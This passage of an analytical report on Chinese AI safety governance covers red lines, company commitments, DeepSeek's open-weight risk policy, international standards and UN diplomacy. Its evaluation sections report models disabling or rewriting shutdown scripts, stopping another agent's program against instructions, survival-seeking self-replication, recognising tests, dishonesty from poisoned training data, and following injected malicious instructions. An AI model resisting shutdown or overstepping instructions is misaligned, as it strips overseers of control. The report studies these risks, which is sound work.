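3. **Weapons.** It should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
4. **Cyberattacks.** It should not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
5. **Deception.** It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

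The other four lines depend on the line on deception. For example, if a model can hide its ability to copy itself, a laboratory cannot know whether the model has crossed the line on replication. The incidents described in version 3.0 suggest that some models have at least come close to the line on deception, though a few cases of cheating on tests do not amount to consistently misleading a regulator.

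The rule on self-improvement is harder to apply. Engineers already use AI to write code and prepare training data, and a laboratory could comply by having a person approve each step. But approval gives little control if that person cannot understand the work. The rule also depends on what counts as human assistance when AI does most of the research.

According to Concordia AI, scientists at a later dialogue in Shanghai in July 2025 signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which again called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design. Neither text binds a government or a company. TC260 has proposed studying common norms, which shows that Chinese regulators are interested in a similar idea, but it has not adopted the five red lines.

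### Human decisions over weapons

China has discussed human control of weapons mainly through the United Nations. In a 2018 position paper, it defined the lethal autonomous weapons that concerned it by five features, including a complete absence of human intervention, no way to stop the weapon once it had started, and an ability to learn that could take it beyond human expectations. China supported a ban on using such weapons, but few armies would want a weapon with all these features. The definition would exclude a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off.

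In December 2021 China submitted a broader position paper on regulating military uses of AI. It asked governments, especially those of major powers, to act prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It said that weapons should remain under human control and that humans should be ultimately responsible for them. It also called for "necessary" interaction between people and machines throughout a weapon's life. This wording lets each army decide how much interaction is necessary and does not require a person to approve every strike.

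Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu warned the Security Council in September 2025 about lethal autonomous weapons and about terrorists misusing AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

China joined the call to action at the first international summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, but did not endorse the blueprint that about 60 countries accepted at the second, in Seoul in September 2024. Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026.

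None of these documents was legally binding, so China gave up little by signing the first and would have given up little by signing the other two. It may have refused because it preferred to work through the United Nations, where it has more influence than at a summit organised by American allies, so its refusals do not prove that it wants machines to make decisions about killing. But if China wanted to reassure its neighbours about its weapons, it missed two easy opportunities to do so.

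### Diplomatic display or conviction

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI recalled in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that, after ChatGPT appeared, some influential commentators argued that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them. On this view, China talks about human control to look responsible to foreigners and gives up nothing by doing so.

The scientists' record is hard to reconcile with the view that their statements on safety are propaganda for foreigners. Huang wrote about superintelligence in 2015, years before any AI safety summit. Most of the sources that Logogram consulted are in Chinese, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Logogram allows that some experts, particularly those who took up the subject recently and have little to say about it, may talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted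 scientists. Those experts would be acting for personal reasons, perhaps vanity, and not to deceive foreigners on the state's behalf.

Officials have more reason to express concern for show. TC260 released version 3.0 in September, as it had the previous two versions, so the date was routine, though it fell shortly before a meeting between Xi and Donald Trump and could look like preparation for the talks. Officials have also expressed concern about control in texts for a domestic audience. In the May 2026 policy, they name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and tell developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents.

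China has also shown that it will delay AI products. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while CAC finished its rules on generative AI. The assessments under those rules dealt mainly with political content, so the delay, often cited as evidence of caution, shows that the state will make companies wait for the sake of political control. It doesn't show whether the state would do the same for a model that resisted shutdown.

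Beijing has not asked developers to slow down, and it is still pushing AI into every industry. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, sees little willingness in China to make and keep robust international commitments on AI safety. He may be right, but a government can believe in a danger and still refuse to bind itself, especially if it expects its rival to cheat.

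It seems most likely that many of the scientists are convinced and the leaders are still deciding. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that AI safety had risen up the leadership's agenda but that they "haven't made up their mind". Xi's speech two months later moved loss of control further up that agenda but did not show what he would give up to prevent it. The draft mandatory standard on agent safety would be a better test than another speech, because Chinese companies would have to bear the cost of meeting it.

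## How Chinese developers and laboratories handle frontier risks

Chinese companies and laboratories deal with frontier risks mostly through voluntary promises, frameworks and tests. These risks include a model copying itself, resisting shutdown or helping someone make a biological weapon. China's binding AI rules do not expressly require developers to check their models for such dangers. The promises have become more specific since December 2024, but most published test results come from laboratories and safety groups rather than the companies that build the models.

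### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, the state-backed body that CAICT manages. They promised to assess models' safety before releasing them to the public and to keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming. According to Zhang and colleagues, they also promised to fix vulnerabilities promptly.

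The signatories updated the commitments in July 2025, at a session CnAISDA convened during the World AI Conference, and five more companies joined. They added a promise to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields" and prevent it in high-risk scenarios. Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse, but the wording is loose enough that a company concerned only with deepfake fraud could claim to have complied. CnAISDA had no known research team of its own, so it was not equipped to check whether companies complied.

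The promises that Zhang and colleagues quote concern testing and repair, and a company can keep them without showing anyone the results. DeepSeek seems to have done roughly that. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company had run internal evaluations of frontier risks. These covered self-replication and cyberattacks, according to Zhang and colleagues, but DeepSeek did not publish them.

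Three months later DeepSeek released its V3.2 model, and Shakeel Hashim found no mention of safety evaluations in the document describing it. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, he acknowledged that the company might have tested the model without saying so. He thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but he worried about later models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so it could not recall a model that turned out to be dangerous.

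### Yellow lines and red lines

The commitments did not give companies a common way to decide when a model was too dangerous. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed one in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which any developer may adopt. The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add safeguards and oversight before going further. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead to limits on the model's release or even its further development.

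The framework sets detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Under it, developers should predict a model's capabilities before training, using the known relationship between model size and performance, then test the model before release and monitor it afterwards. One biological red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework lists two sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, for measuring how close a model is to crossing that line.

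These tests can show that a model knows a lot of biology. It is harder to say what score means the model would enable someone to succeed who would otherwise have failed, since that person also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Setting the threshold therefore takes judgment, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to be lenient.

### The February 2026 evaluation

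The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also tested models itself. Its first report covered seven areas of risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests for five of them: cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and development, and self-replication. It did not update the tests for biological and chemical risks or for collusion between agents.

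The researchers selected 13 models available by the end of January 2026. Eight were Chinese, from Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Tencent, and five were American, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers had published the weights of seven. The text mentions DeepSeek among the model families covered, but the table of tested models includes no DeepSeek models, a large omission given how many people use them.

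To test for cyberattack abilities, the researchers first asked models to break into a practice server and find hidden text. The models solved many easy and medium tasks but failed those that required long planning, and rarely recovered from an early mistake. The researchers also expanded a more realistic set of tests to 32 simulated environments. The weakness in long planning may not have lasted, since the newer American models on Chen Yixin's September list of risks came out after these tests.

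The finding on deception is more troubling for regulators. When Liu and colleagues contaminated 1% to 5% of a model's training examples, the model also became dishonest on unrelated subjects. Under the 2024 technical document described earlier, a company can pass a manual check of its training data with up to 4% of the sampled items unacceptable. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the official check covers illegal or otherwise prohibited content, while the researchers used examples of bad behaviour. But the result suggests that a small share of bad data can do a lot of damage.

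Models that reason before they answer were much better at persuading other models than earlier generations were. The researchers devised a training method that reduced the resulting shifts of opinion by up to 62%, apparently without making the models less capable. They had less success with agents that build up their own memory and tools. These agents sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts, and reminding them to be safe gave only "superficial protection". But agents that interacted with other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI, did not seem to become less safe.

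The self-replication tests included a new scenario in which a model had scarce resources and was repeatedly threatened with termination. The researchers reported dangerous behaviour there too, some of it apparently aimed at survival. The tests were staged, and a model that copies itself in a laboratory might fail to do so on a well-defended network. But Chinese officials would need tests like these if they wanted to act on their statements about loss of control.

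CAICT's test of code-writing models, reported in November 2025, was narrower and closer to regulators' concerns. It rated two of the 15 models high risk. Among other things, it examined how often people without professional skills could get a model to produce complete attack code. This is useful to measure because a model may only save an expert time but may let a beginner do something they previously could not. All 15 models were Chinese, so the result cannot show whether Chinese models are more dangerous than foreign ones.

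### DeepSeek's three levels

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, its term for frontier risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), it has been described as China's first frontier risk policy written specifically for open weights.

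DeepSeek offers its models on its own servers and as downloadable weights, and it will now approve the two separately. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), approval to offer a model on the company's servers does not authorise releasing its weights. The approvals are separate because many of the safeguards, including filters that can block dangerous requests or answers, run on DeepSeek's servers and are not part of the downloaded weights. The company will therefore turn those filters off when it tests any model whose weights it plans to release.

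DeepSeek will then compare the model with its rivals in each of the four areas and assign a level:

| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the standard safety assessments |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards against the risks found, and approval by the ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing the model in stages |
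| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, with an internal record, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red-line analysis estimates how much risk remains after DeepSeek has added its safeguards and compares this with the level the company considers unacceptable. If a new model matched the best American models at cyberattacks but was well behind other open models in biology, it would be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology. DeepSeek would have to show that, even without the filters on its servers, the model stayed safely below the red line for cyberattacks. If it couldn't, it would have to withhold the weights, however harmless the model was in biology.

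The company could withhold the weights without abandoning the model. Inc. Russia reported that the company could delay publication, substitute a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, and that it would decide separately whether to offer the model online.

Liu Xiaojie's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy distinguishes a model that is merely able to deceive from one that is also inclined to. The ethics committee will have at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and product, and may invite outside experts. DeepSeek has promised to keep the teams that test models independent of those that release them.

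This is a change for the company. According to Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that even the strongest models would be open. DeepSeek still says it is committed to open weights, and it has not named any model it will withhold.

### Measuring danger against rivals

The levels compare a model with its competitors rather than with a fixed standard of danger. A fair argument for this is that if criminals can already download a better model, a slightly worse one gives them little that is new. But if another company publishes a dangerous model first, DeepSeek could class a slightly weaker one as L1 and skip the red-line analysis, which is the policy's main safeguard. The standard assessments might still catch the problem.

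The capability each level covers also rises as the technology advances, so an L2 model released in 2028 could be more capable than any L3 model of today. The safety-margin condition applies to L3, so it might rarely matter while DeepSeek stays behind the leading closed models. DeepSeek would presumably refuse to publish a model that it judged to be over a red line, but the press accounts describe no duty to prove a safety margin at L2.

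Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek has applied its rules properly. The company sets no fixed numerical limits, and its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and the "emerging international discussion", according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. It has promised that future model cards, the documents that accompany its models, will state which risks it evaluated and why it published the weights. It has not promised to publish the full analysis behind a decision on an L3 model, so only DeepSeek can confirm that the policy's most important condition has been met.

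Actualno presents DeepSeek's policy as a direct result of official concern, including the warnings in Safety Framework 3.0 about models that resist shutdown. The timing is consistent with that account, but the policy borrows most clearly from scientists. ChinaTechNews reports that it refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework. This suggests that a voluntary framework can influence a leading company, or at least its written policy, without an order from the state.

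### What outside testers found

Two Chinese groups tested DeepSeek's models in the weeks before the company published the policy. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including one involving blackmail, Reuters reported in *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, carried by The Straits Times. But when warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When the testers told it to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2%.

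The drop suggests that the model was mainly trying to finish its task. Fangcun's researchers thought so too, writing that its "drive to finish the job can still override caution". This is less sinister than self-preservation, but the difference matters little to an engineer who needs to stop a runaway agent. Even 2% is a high failure rate for an off switch. In a separate test, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although it had been told to leave the program alone.

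Concordia AI tested V4 Pro in November and found only limited abilities to self-replicate and deceive, but some cases of resistance to shutdown, the Israeli news site Ynet reported. According to ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. If those rates are typical, testing only the online service would make the downloadable model look much safer than it is, which supports DeepSeek's decision to test without filters.

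Fangcun said that DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing power or private access, whereas DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's test, according to Ynet. A commissioned tester can often see more, but the company may also decide what the tester examines. Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so neither group's figures necessarily show how it behaves in ordinary use.

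The United States government had been much harsher about earlier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their tasks. The announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", which makes the complaint by Wang Lihong of CAC about foreign test reports understandable. But a biased rival can still run a sound test. The later Chinese tests examined different behaviour, so they do not confirm the American figures, but they do make it harder to dismiss every criticism of DeepSeek as propaganda.

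### What companies still don't publish

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety test results for 3.6% of them, or about 31, Actualno reported. This percentage probably overstates the problem if many of the 857 are small variants of the same model, since a company might reasonably test only the strongest. Companies may also have run tests that they didn't publish. Still, a customer choosing among these models would usually find no safety test results from the developer.

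DeepSeek's *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek* explains in general terms how the company trains its models and warns users about hallucination and abuse, according to Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training*. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company a score of zero for disclosure of how it acquired its training data, even though DeepSeek had mentioned web pages, e-books and licensed data.

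Alibaba and Tencent had released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks before DeepSeek announced its policy, according to Actualno. This is a more concrete step than signing a commitment, but outsiders would need to test the weights to know how much ability remains and how easily someone could restore it.

### The developers' side

Many of Chinese developers' public services face the CAC's compulsory filing and assessment before launch, while an American company releasing a similar chatbot faces no comparable federal requirement. Developers can fairly cite this against claims that Chinese models are untested. It is weaker evidence on frontier risks, which the checks mostly leave out, and on open weights, which may fall outside the rules altogether.

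The state may even discourage disclosure. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao cite experts who think Beijing's caution leads companies to keep information about risks confidential. A developer that discloses that its model can help with cyberattacks might win praise from foreign researchers but draw scrutiny from regulators at home. Developers have also criticized the state's own transparency. According to an article reposted by MEXC, DeepSeek called for clearer guidance and independent monitoring.

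Limited resources are another reason. Testing takes specialists and computing power, and American export controls make advanced chips scarce, so chips used for safety tests can't be used for training. A small company could reasonably rely on a laboratory such as CAICT for difficult tests. That argument is no longer very convincing for DeepSeek, which recently raised about $15 billion at a valuation of around $86 billion, according to Ynet.

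Developers also argue that open weights are a form of transparency. Anyone can examine a published model, and people defending computer networks can run it on their own machines. Xi Jinping has encouraged open source too, although Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* pointed out that he called for security and controllability in the same speech. Open weights do allow outsiders to inspect a model, but only after the company has published it.

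Liu Xiaojie doubted whether companies would keep their safety promises when these conflicted with commercial interests. DeepSeek's first L3 model will be a good test of this, because open weights made the company popular and withholding them would send some customers to its competitors. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make frontier developers maintain policies setting out in advance what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. California already requires large developers to publish and follow such policies. Chinese regulators could instead let companies submit their results in confidence, which would reduce the fear of disclosure. Foreign users of the weights would then have to trust the regulator as well as the company.

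## China's aims in international technical standards

If everyone tested AI in the same way, foreign users would have less need to trust the claims of Chinese companies and regulators. International standards bodies agree on common testing methods, and China has become one of their most active members.

A principle states an aim, a law creates a duty, and a technical standard describes how to do or measure something. One principle, for example, is that people should be able to stop an AI agent. A law might require companies to give every agent an off switch. A standard would define what counts as stopping, set a time limit and describe how to test whether the agent meets it.

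Most standards are voluntary, but they can gain legal force when a buyer writes them into a contract or a legislature refers to them in a law. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base product regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a standard agreed by a committee of engineers can affect what a country may demand of imports.

China's mandatory national standards are closer to law. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) ordered work on 29 of them in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), listing security requirements for AI agents first. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) proposed the agent standard, and the state-owned telecom operator China Mobile is leading the drafting, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). The draft covers permissions, logs, human intervention in high-risk operations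 and emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that "agent" lacked a clear definition and that binding rules could come too early.

### How a proposal becomes an international standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, and each full member has one vote. The American body, ANSI, provides the secretariat, and Wael Diab is chairman until the end of 2027, according to ISO.

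China's best-known AI proposal at ISO is TS 25568, a guide to handling the risks of generative AI. To justify a new standard, the proposers argued in ISO's *New Work Item Proposal* that the main guide to AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, listed no sources of risk specific to generative AI, and that no existing standard divided responsibility among the companies involved. For instance, a firm that builds an app on someone else's model can do little about flaws in the training data, so making it answer for them would be wasteful.

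The members' vote on whether to start the project opened on 30 October 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568*. A proposal needs enough votes and enough countries willing to send experts. Britain's standards body, BSI, posted the proposal for public comment. The project began on 12 February 2025 in SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, according to DIN's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*.

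Experts in the working group then wrote a draft. By 8 May 2026 it had reached the committee stage, in which national bodies examine and comment on the text, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 25568*. ISO has since listed it as a draft in the approval phase. TS 25568 will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing. It can skip the longer enquiry that a full international standard goes through, but members still have to approve it.

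In November 2026, two years after the first vote, China's market regulator called the guide the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI, Global Times reported. The claim is about proposals, and existing ISO standards on AI risk already apply to generative models in a general way.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments, though companies can join its technical work and submit proposals. If a study group accepts a proposal, its members draft a text. On a purely technical subject, the group can then open a four-week comment period and approve the text if nobody raises a serious objection. When a text has consequences for policy or regulation, the ITU formally consults governments, and one government can block the text at the approval meeting. Approved texts, called Recommendations, are voluntary.

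### What China asks for

In point 8 of the 2025 Action Plan, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for more dialogue among national standards bodies and supported the role of the ITU, ISO and IEC. It wanted industry to help write and revise standards faster, especially on security, industrial uses and ethics. It said the result should be "scientific, transparent, and inclusive", and that different countries' standards should be compatible. Elsewhere in the plan, the ministry proposed a unified system of standards for computing power and standards for AI's use of energy and water.

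The request to use existing bodies more is mostly uncontroversial. The three bodies the ministry named organise their membership largely by country. It did not name the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet protocols and in which individual engineers take part, although Alibaba follows the task force's work on agents. A government that wants states to lead would prefer the three named bodies, but they are also the obvious examples for any diplomat to give.

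At home, TC260 published a draft plan for a system of AI safety standards in January 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025) describes how TC260 matched standards to the hazards in version 1.0 of its Safety Framework, from faulty algorithms to ethical risks. This matching shows which hazards still have no standard. At the time, TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards on AI security and was working on six more, plus one mandatory standard.

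The consultation closed on 21 February 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closes consultation on draft “Artificial Intelligence Safety Standard System (V1.0)”* (2025) lists no final version. The work has continued, and in spring 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI security under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. SESEC reported that the group's 89 members include the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens. TC260 also created a study group whose tasks include helping Chinese proposals through international bodies.

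The industry ministry, MIIT, also has an ethics programme, and it helped to guide the action plan on international AI ethics that the World AI Conference in Shanghai released on 17 July 2026. The plan calls on countries to manage ethics throughout an AI system's life, grade risks, regulate flexibly and share responsibility along the supply chain, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). It also encourages developers to release open-source tools for explaining models, protecting privacy and reducing bias. A month later, vice minister Xin Guobin said the plan had drawn an active response, according to udn's *陸工信部副部長：中國已經有近200項人工智慧關鍵標準成功研製*.

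An engineer could not test a model against these principles. The plan also calls on each country to act in light of its national conditions. This makes the plan easy to sign, but it is in tension with point 8, since standards are useful across borders mainly when countries give up some of their own practices.

### Common benchmarks and mutual recognition

Some Chinese experts want international benchmarks for AI as well as shared principles. According to Global Times, Pan Jianfeng, chief scientist at the security company 360 Group, called in July 2026 for a single, mutually recognized international system of benchmarks for measuring and evaluating AI's uncertainty. The Foreign Ministry had already proposed "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment" in the 2025 plan, as one way to help developing countries.

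Under mutual recognition, a model that had passed a test in Shanghai would not have to repeat it in Berlin or Nairobi. This would save small companies money and help countries with no testers of their own. A co-chair at a UN dialogue on AI governance listed conditions for mutual recognition, including shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documents and evaluation in several languages, according to the UN transcript.

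The laboratories would also have to run the same test, because small differences can change the results. In Fangcun AI's tests of DeepSeek, one added instruction sharply reduced the model's resistance to shutdown. Two competent laboratories could therefore publish very different figures for the same model, so a standard would have to specify the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and whether the provider's filters are on. Someone would have to inspect the laboratories, and each report would have to identify the exact version of the model.

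In 2026, China's market regulator and state planner issued a guide intended to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable", in the words of Huanqiu, partly by building reference datasets. In measurement science, a result is "traceable" if it can be linked to an agreed reference, as a shop's scales can be to a standard kilogram. AI safety does not yet have such a reference. A reference set of questions also loses its value once developers train on it, and governments may not want to share their best questions about biological weapons with a rival.

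Governments could more easily recognise each other's test measurements than each other's verdicts on whether a model is safe enough. A European regulator could accept a Chinese laboratory's figure for how often a model resists shutdown and still apply its own limit. The regulator would have little use for the model's score on refusing politically prohibited questions, which China's recommended standard GB/T 45654-2025 requires providers to test. Mutual recognition of test results is therefore plausible for cyberattacks, shutdown and perhaps biological risks, where governments want roughly the same information.

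### How much weight China has

Chinese officials and outside observers give very different counts of China's AI standards, mostly because they count different things.

| What was counted | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Published SC 42 documents that Chinese experts led | 6, with 5 more in progress | December 2025 |
| Chinese registrations in SC 42 | 155 | November 2026 |
| Chinese experts registered in ISO and IEC work on AI | Nearly 400 | November 2026 |
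| International AI standards whose development China has led | 78 | November 2026 |
| New proposals to international bodies, all subjects | 288 | January to August 2026 |

The first row comes from SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). The market regulator's figure of 78 covers other committees, including those on smart cities and manufacturing, and evidently includes drafts, since the regulator mentioned TS 25568 at the same briefing. IT Home reported the 155 as registrations, so the figure may include the same expert more than once. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported the proposals in the last row, which include solid-state batteries. None of these figures gives China's share of the total.

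Leadership posts are better evidence of influence than headcounts, because a convenor runs the meetings and guides the drafting. SESEC found that in December 2025 Chinese experts led two of SC 42's five working groups, the ones on data and on computational approaches. But a chair still has to answer to other countries. When SC 42's parent committee met in Chengdu in November 2025, Japan, the United States and Britain questioned the Chinese chair of a subcommittee on brain-computer interfaces about the subcommittee's scope, according to a Chinese account that SESEC relayed.

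China may have more weight at the ITU. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs its security group, Study Group 17, said in Wuzhen in November 2026 that long-term planning and a large corporate ecosystem had made China the group's "largest partner". He described joint work with Alibaba and other firms on a digital identity standard that would work across platforms (China Economic Net, *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance*, 2026). Taddei is well placed to know, but "partner" might refer to proposals, experts or money, and he was speaking to state media at a conference that CAC helped to found.

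### A Chinese standard and its ISO counterpart

GB/T 46347-2025, published in October 2025, is a Chinese standard for judging how well an organisation manages AI risks. The closest international counterpart is ISO/IEC 23894, the guide that the proposers of TS 25568 found too general. Europe adopted that guide as a standard in 2024.

The two have much the same core, in which an organisation identifies its risks, assesses them, acts on them, monitors the results and reviews the process. Both build on ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) points out that a company could therefore run one process for China and Europe.

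The Chinese drafters then added a scoring system that covers six areas, including planning and risk treatment, and grades an organisation from an "initial" to an "optimization" level. The ISO document is guidance and contains no grades. The drafters also drew on TC260's Safety Framework and treated information cocoons as a core source of risk, alongside bias and privacy.

None of this prevents a company from meeting both standards, but a high grade under the Chinese one does not prove that its products comply with the European Union's AI Act. The grade describes an organisation, while the Act sets duties for particular products. A company could earn the top level in China and still sell a recruitment tool that fails European requirements. The Chinese standard is voluntary, but SESEC expects large Chinese customers to start asking for it, after trials in software, finance and other industries.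 A European supplier might then have to pay for both assessments, even though much of the paperwork overlaps. The International Chamber of Commerce warned of this sort of fragmentation in *AI governance and standards* (2025).

China is preparing to do something similar with TS 25568. Alibaba Cloud staff who contribute to the international text have also proposed a national standard on the same subject. According to SESEC, they borrowed the international framework, but one of them said the technical specifications were unlikely to suit China without substantial changes. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national version first. China would then be leading an international standard it did not plan to adopt as written, which would weaken its call for interoperability in point 8.

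### Commercial advantage and state control

Critics accuse China of using standards to spread its companies' technology, and Chinese officials and experts say much of this themselves. In its 2024 guide to AI standards, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, MIIT said its goal was to seize development opportunities in the AI industry. According to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), the working group for international matters in China's counterpart to SC 42 plans to turn Chinese standards into international ones and take leading roles in AI governance and data. In Global Times' *Chinese expert elected inaugural chair of new IEC subcommittee on advanced manufacturing*, Cao Heping of Peking University said that those who draft international standards gain a favourable position in global competition.

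Huawei can gain a large advantage from a standard that describes how it already builds something, because competitors must redesign their products while Huawei keeps selling its own. It may also hold patents that others need to license. But committees can choose a company's method because it is good, so a commercial motive justifies reading a proposal carefully, not rejecting it.

The other accusation is that China writes its norms of state control into standards. The six documents that Chinese experts led in SC 42 provide little evidence for this. Their subjects include data quality, classification performance, computing devices and the controllability of automated systems, which safety researchers outside China also want.

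Identity standards deserve more suspicion. Chinese committees are working on identity codes for agents and humanoid robots, and study group 17 is working with Alibaba on digital identity. Like the identity records that Chinese services already keep, these codes could be useful to both accident investigators and political police. A common international system would make surveillance easier in any country with weak privacy laws. The standard would not require this surveillance, but its drafters could make it harder by limiting what each service reveals.

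China's defenders reply that every large power does the same, and they are mostly right about commerce. An American body runs SC 42's secretariat, and in January 2026 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute published a security standard for AI that IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026) described as "globally applicable". As the world's second AI power, China would naturally want to help draft the standards. Chinese officials also have a grievance, because their representatives had little part in setting the rules of the early internet, as DigiChina's *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* explains.

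The reply is less convincing on state control. A standard that made dissidents easier to monitor would harm them whichever country had proposed it, and American or European self-interest would not lessen that harm, so such a proposal has to be judged on its text.

It is also unclear how much of a Chinese proposal survives in the final text. Chinese proposals can fail. In 2019 Huawei and its partners proposed New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, at the ITU. Western governments and internet engineers objected, partly because they feared it would give states more control over networks, and the ITU did not take it up. TS 25568 has got much further, but Alibaba Cloud's doubts about using it in China suggest that the international text is not just a translation of a Chinese rule. Those doubts might equally mean that the drafters always intended a more general text for foreign users.

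The number of projects China leads does not show how much it shapes the content of the resulting standards. Measuring that would require comparing first drafts with published texts clause by clause, but ISO keeps its committees' working documents behind a login. Once ISO publishes TS 25568, outsiders will at least be able to check whether it keeps the division of responsibility that China asked for in the original proposal.

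## The United Nations, sovereignty and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China wants governments to use the United Nations to settle political questions about AI, such as which systems are too dangerous for anyone to build. A standards committee can define how to test an agent's off switch, but it cannot make decisions like these. Chinese diplomats argue that AI affects every country, so every country should have an equal say in the rules. They say the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI because it is the only political body to which almost every country belongs.

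China has argued since 2023 that the UN should lead on AI. Yet in 2026 it founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, outside the UN, and it is not obvious how this is consistent with its support for UN leadership.

### The Governance Initiative of 2023

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. In 2025, the government submitted the text to a UN commission as China's contribution to a discussion of science and technology. The initiative opens by describing AI governance as a common task for all countries because it affects the fate of humanity.

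China said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. "Social system" is a diplomatic term for the form of government, so a one-party state would have the same standing as a democracy. China also wanted developing countries to have a stronger voice, and it opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back.

The Initiative also includes a rule on sovereignty, each state's right to run its own affairs. It says that companies supplying AI abroad should obey the host country's laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion there or interfere in its internal affairs. A small country with no AI industry has good reason to want this, since its voters might consult a foreign chatbot before the next election. But the same rule would let a government require foreign chatbots to comply with its censorship.

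China said it supported discussions within the United Nations framework about setting up an international institution to govern AI, a statement that later became more important.

Chinese texts often move between an equal right to use AI and an equal say over its rules without noting the difference. Lesotho, for example, could vote on every AI treaty and still have no advanced chips. Since 2023, Chinese texts have discussed access to the technology much more than voting.

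### The 2024 resolution and the 2025 plan

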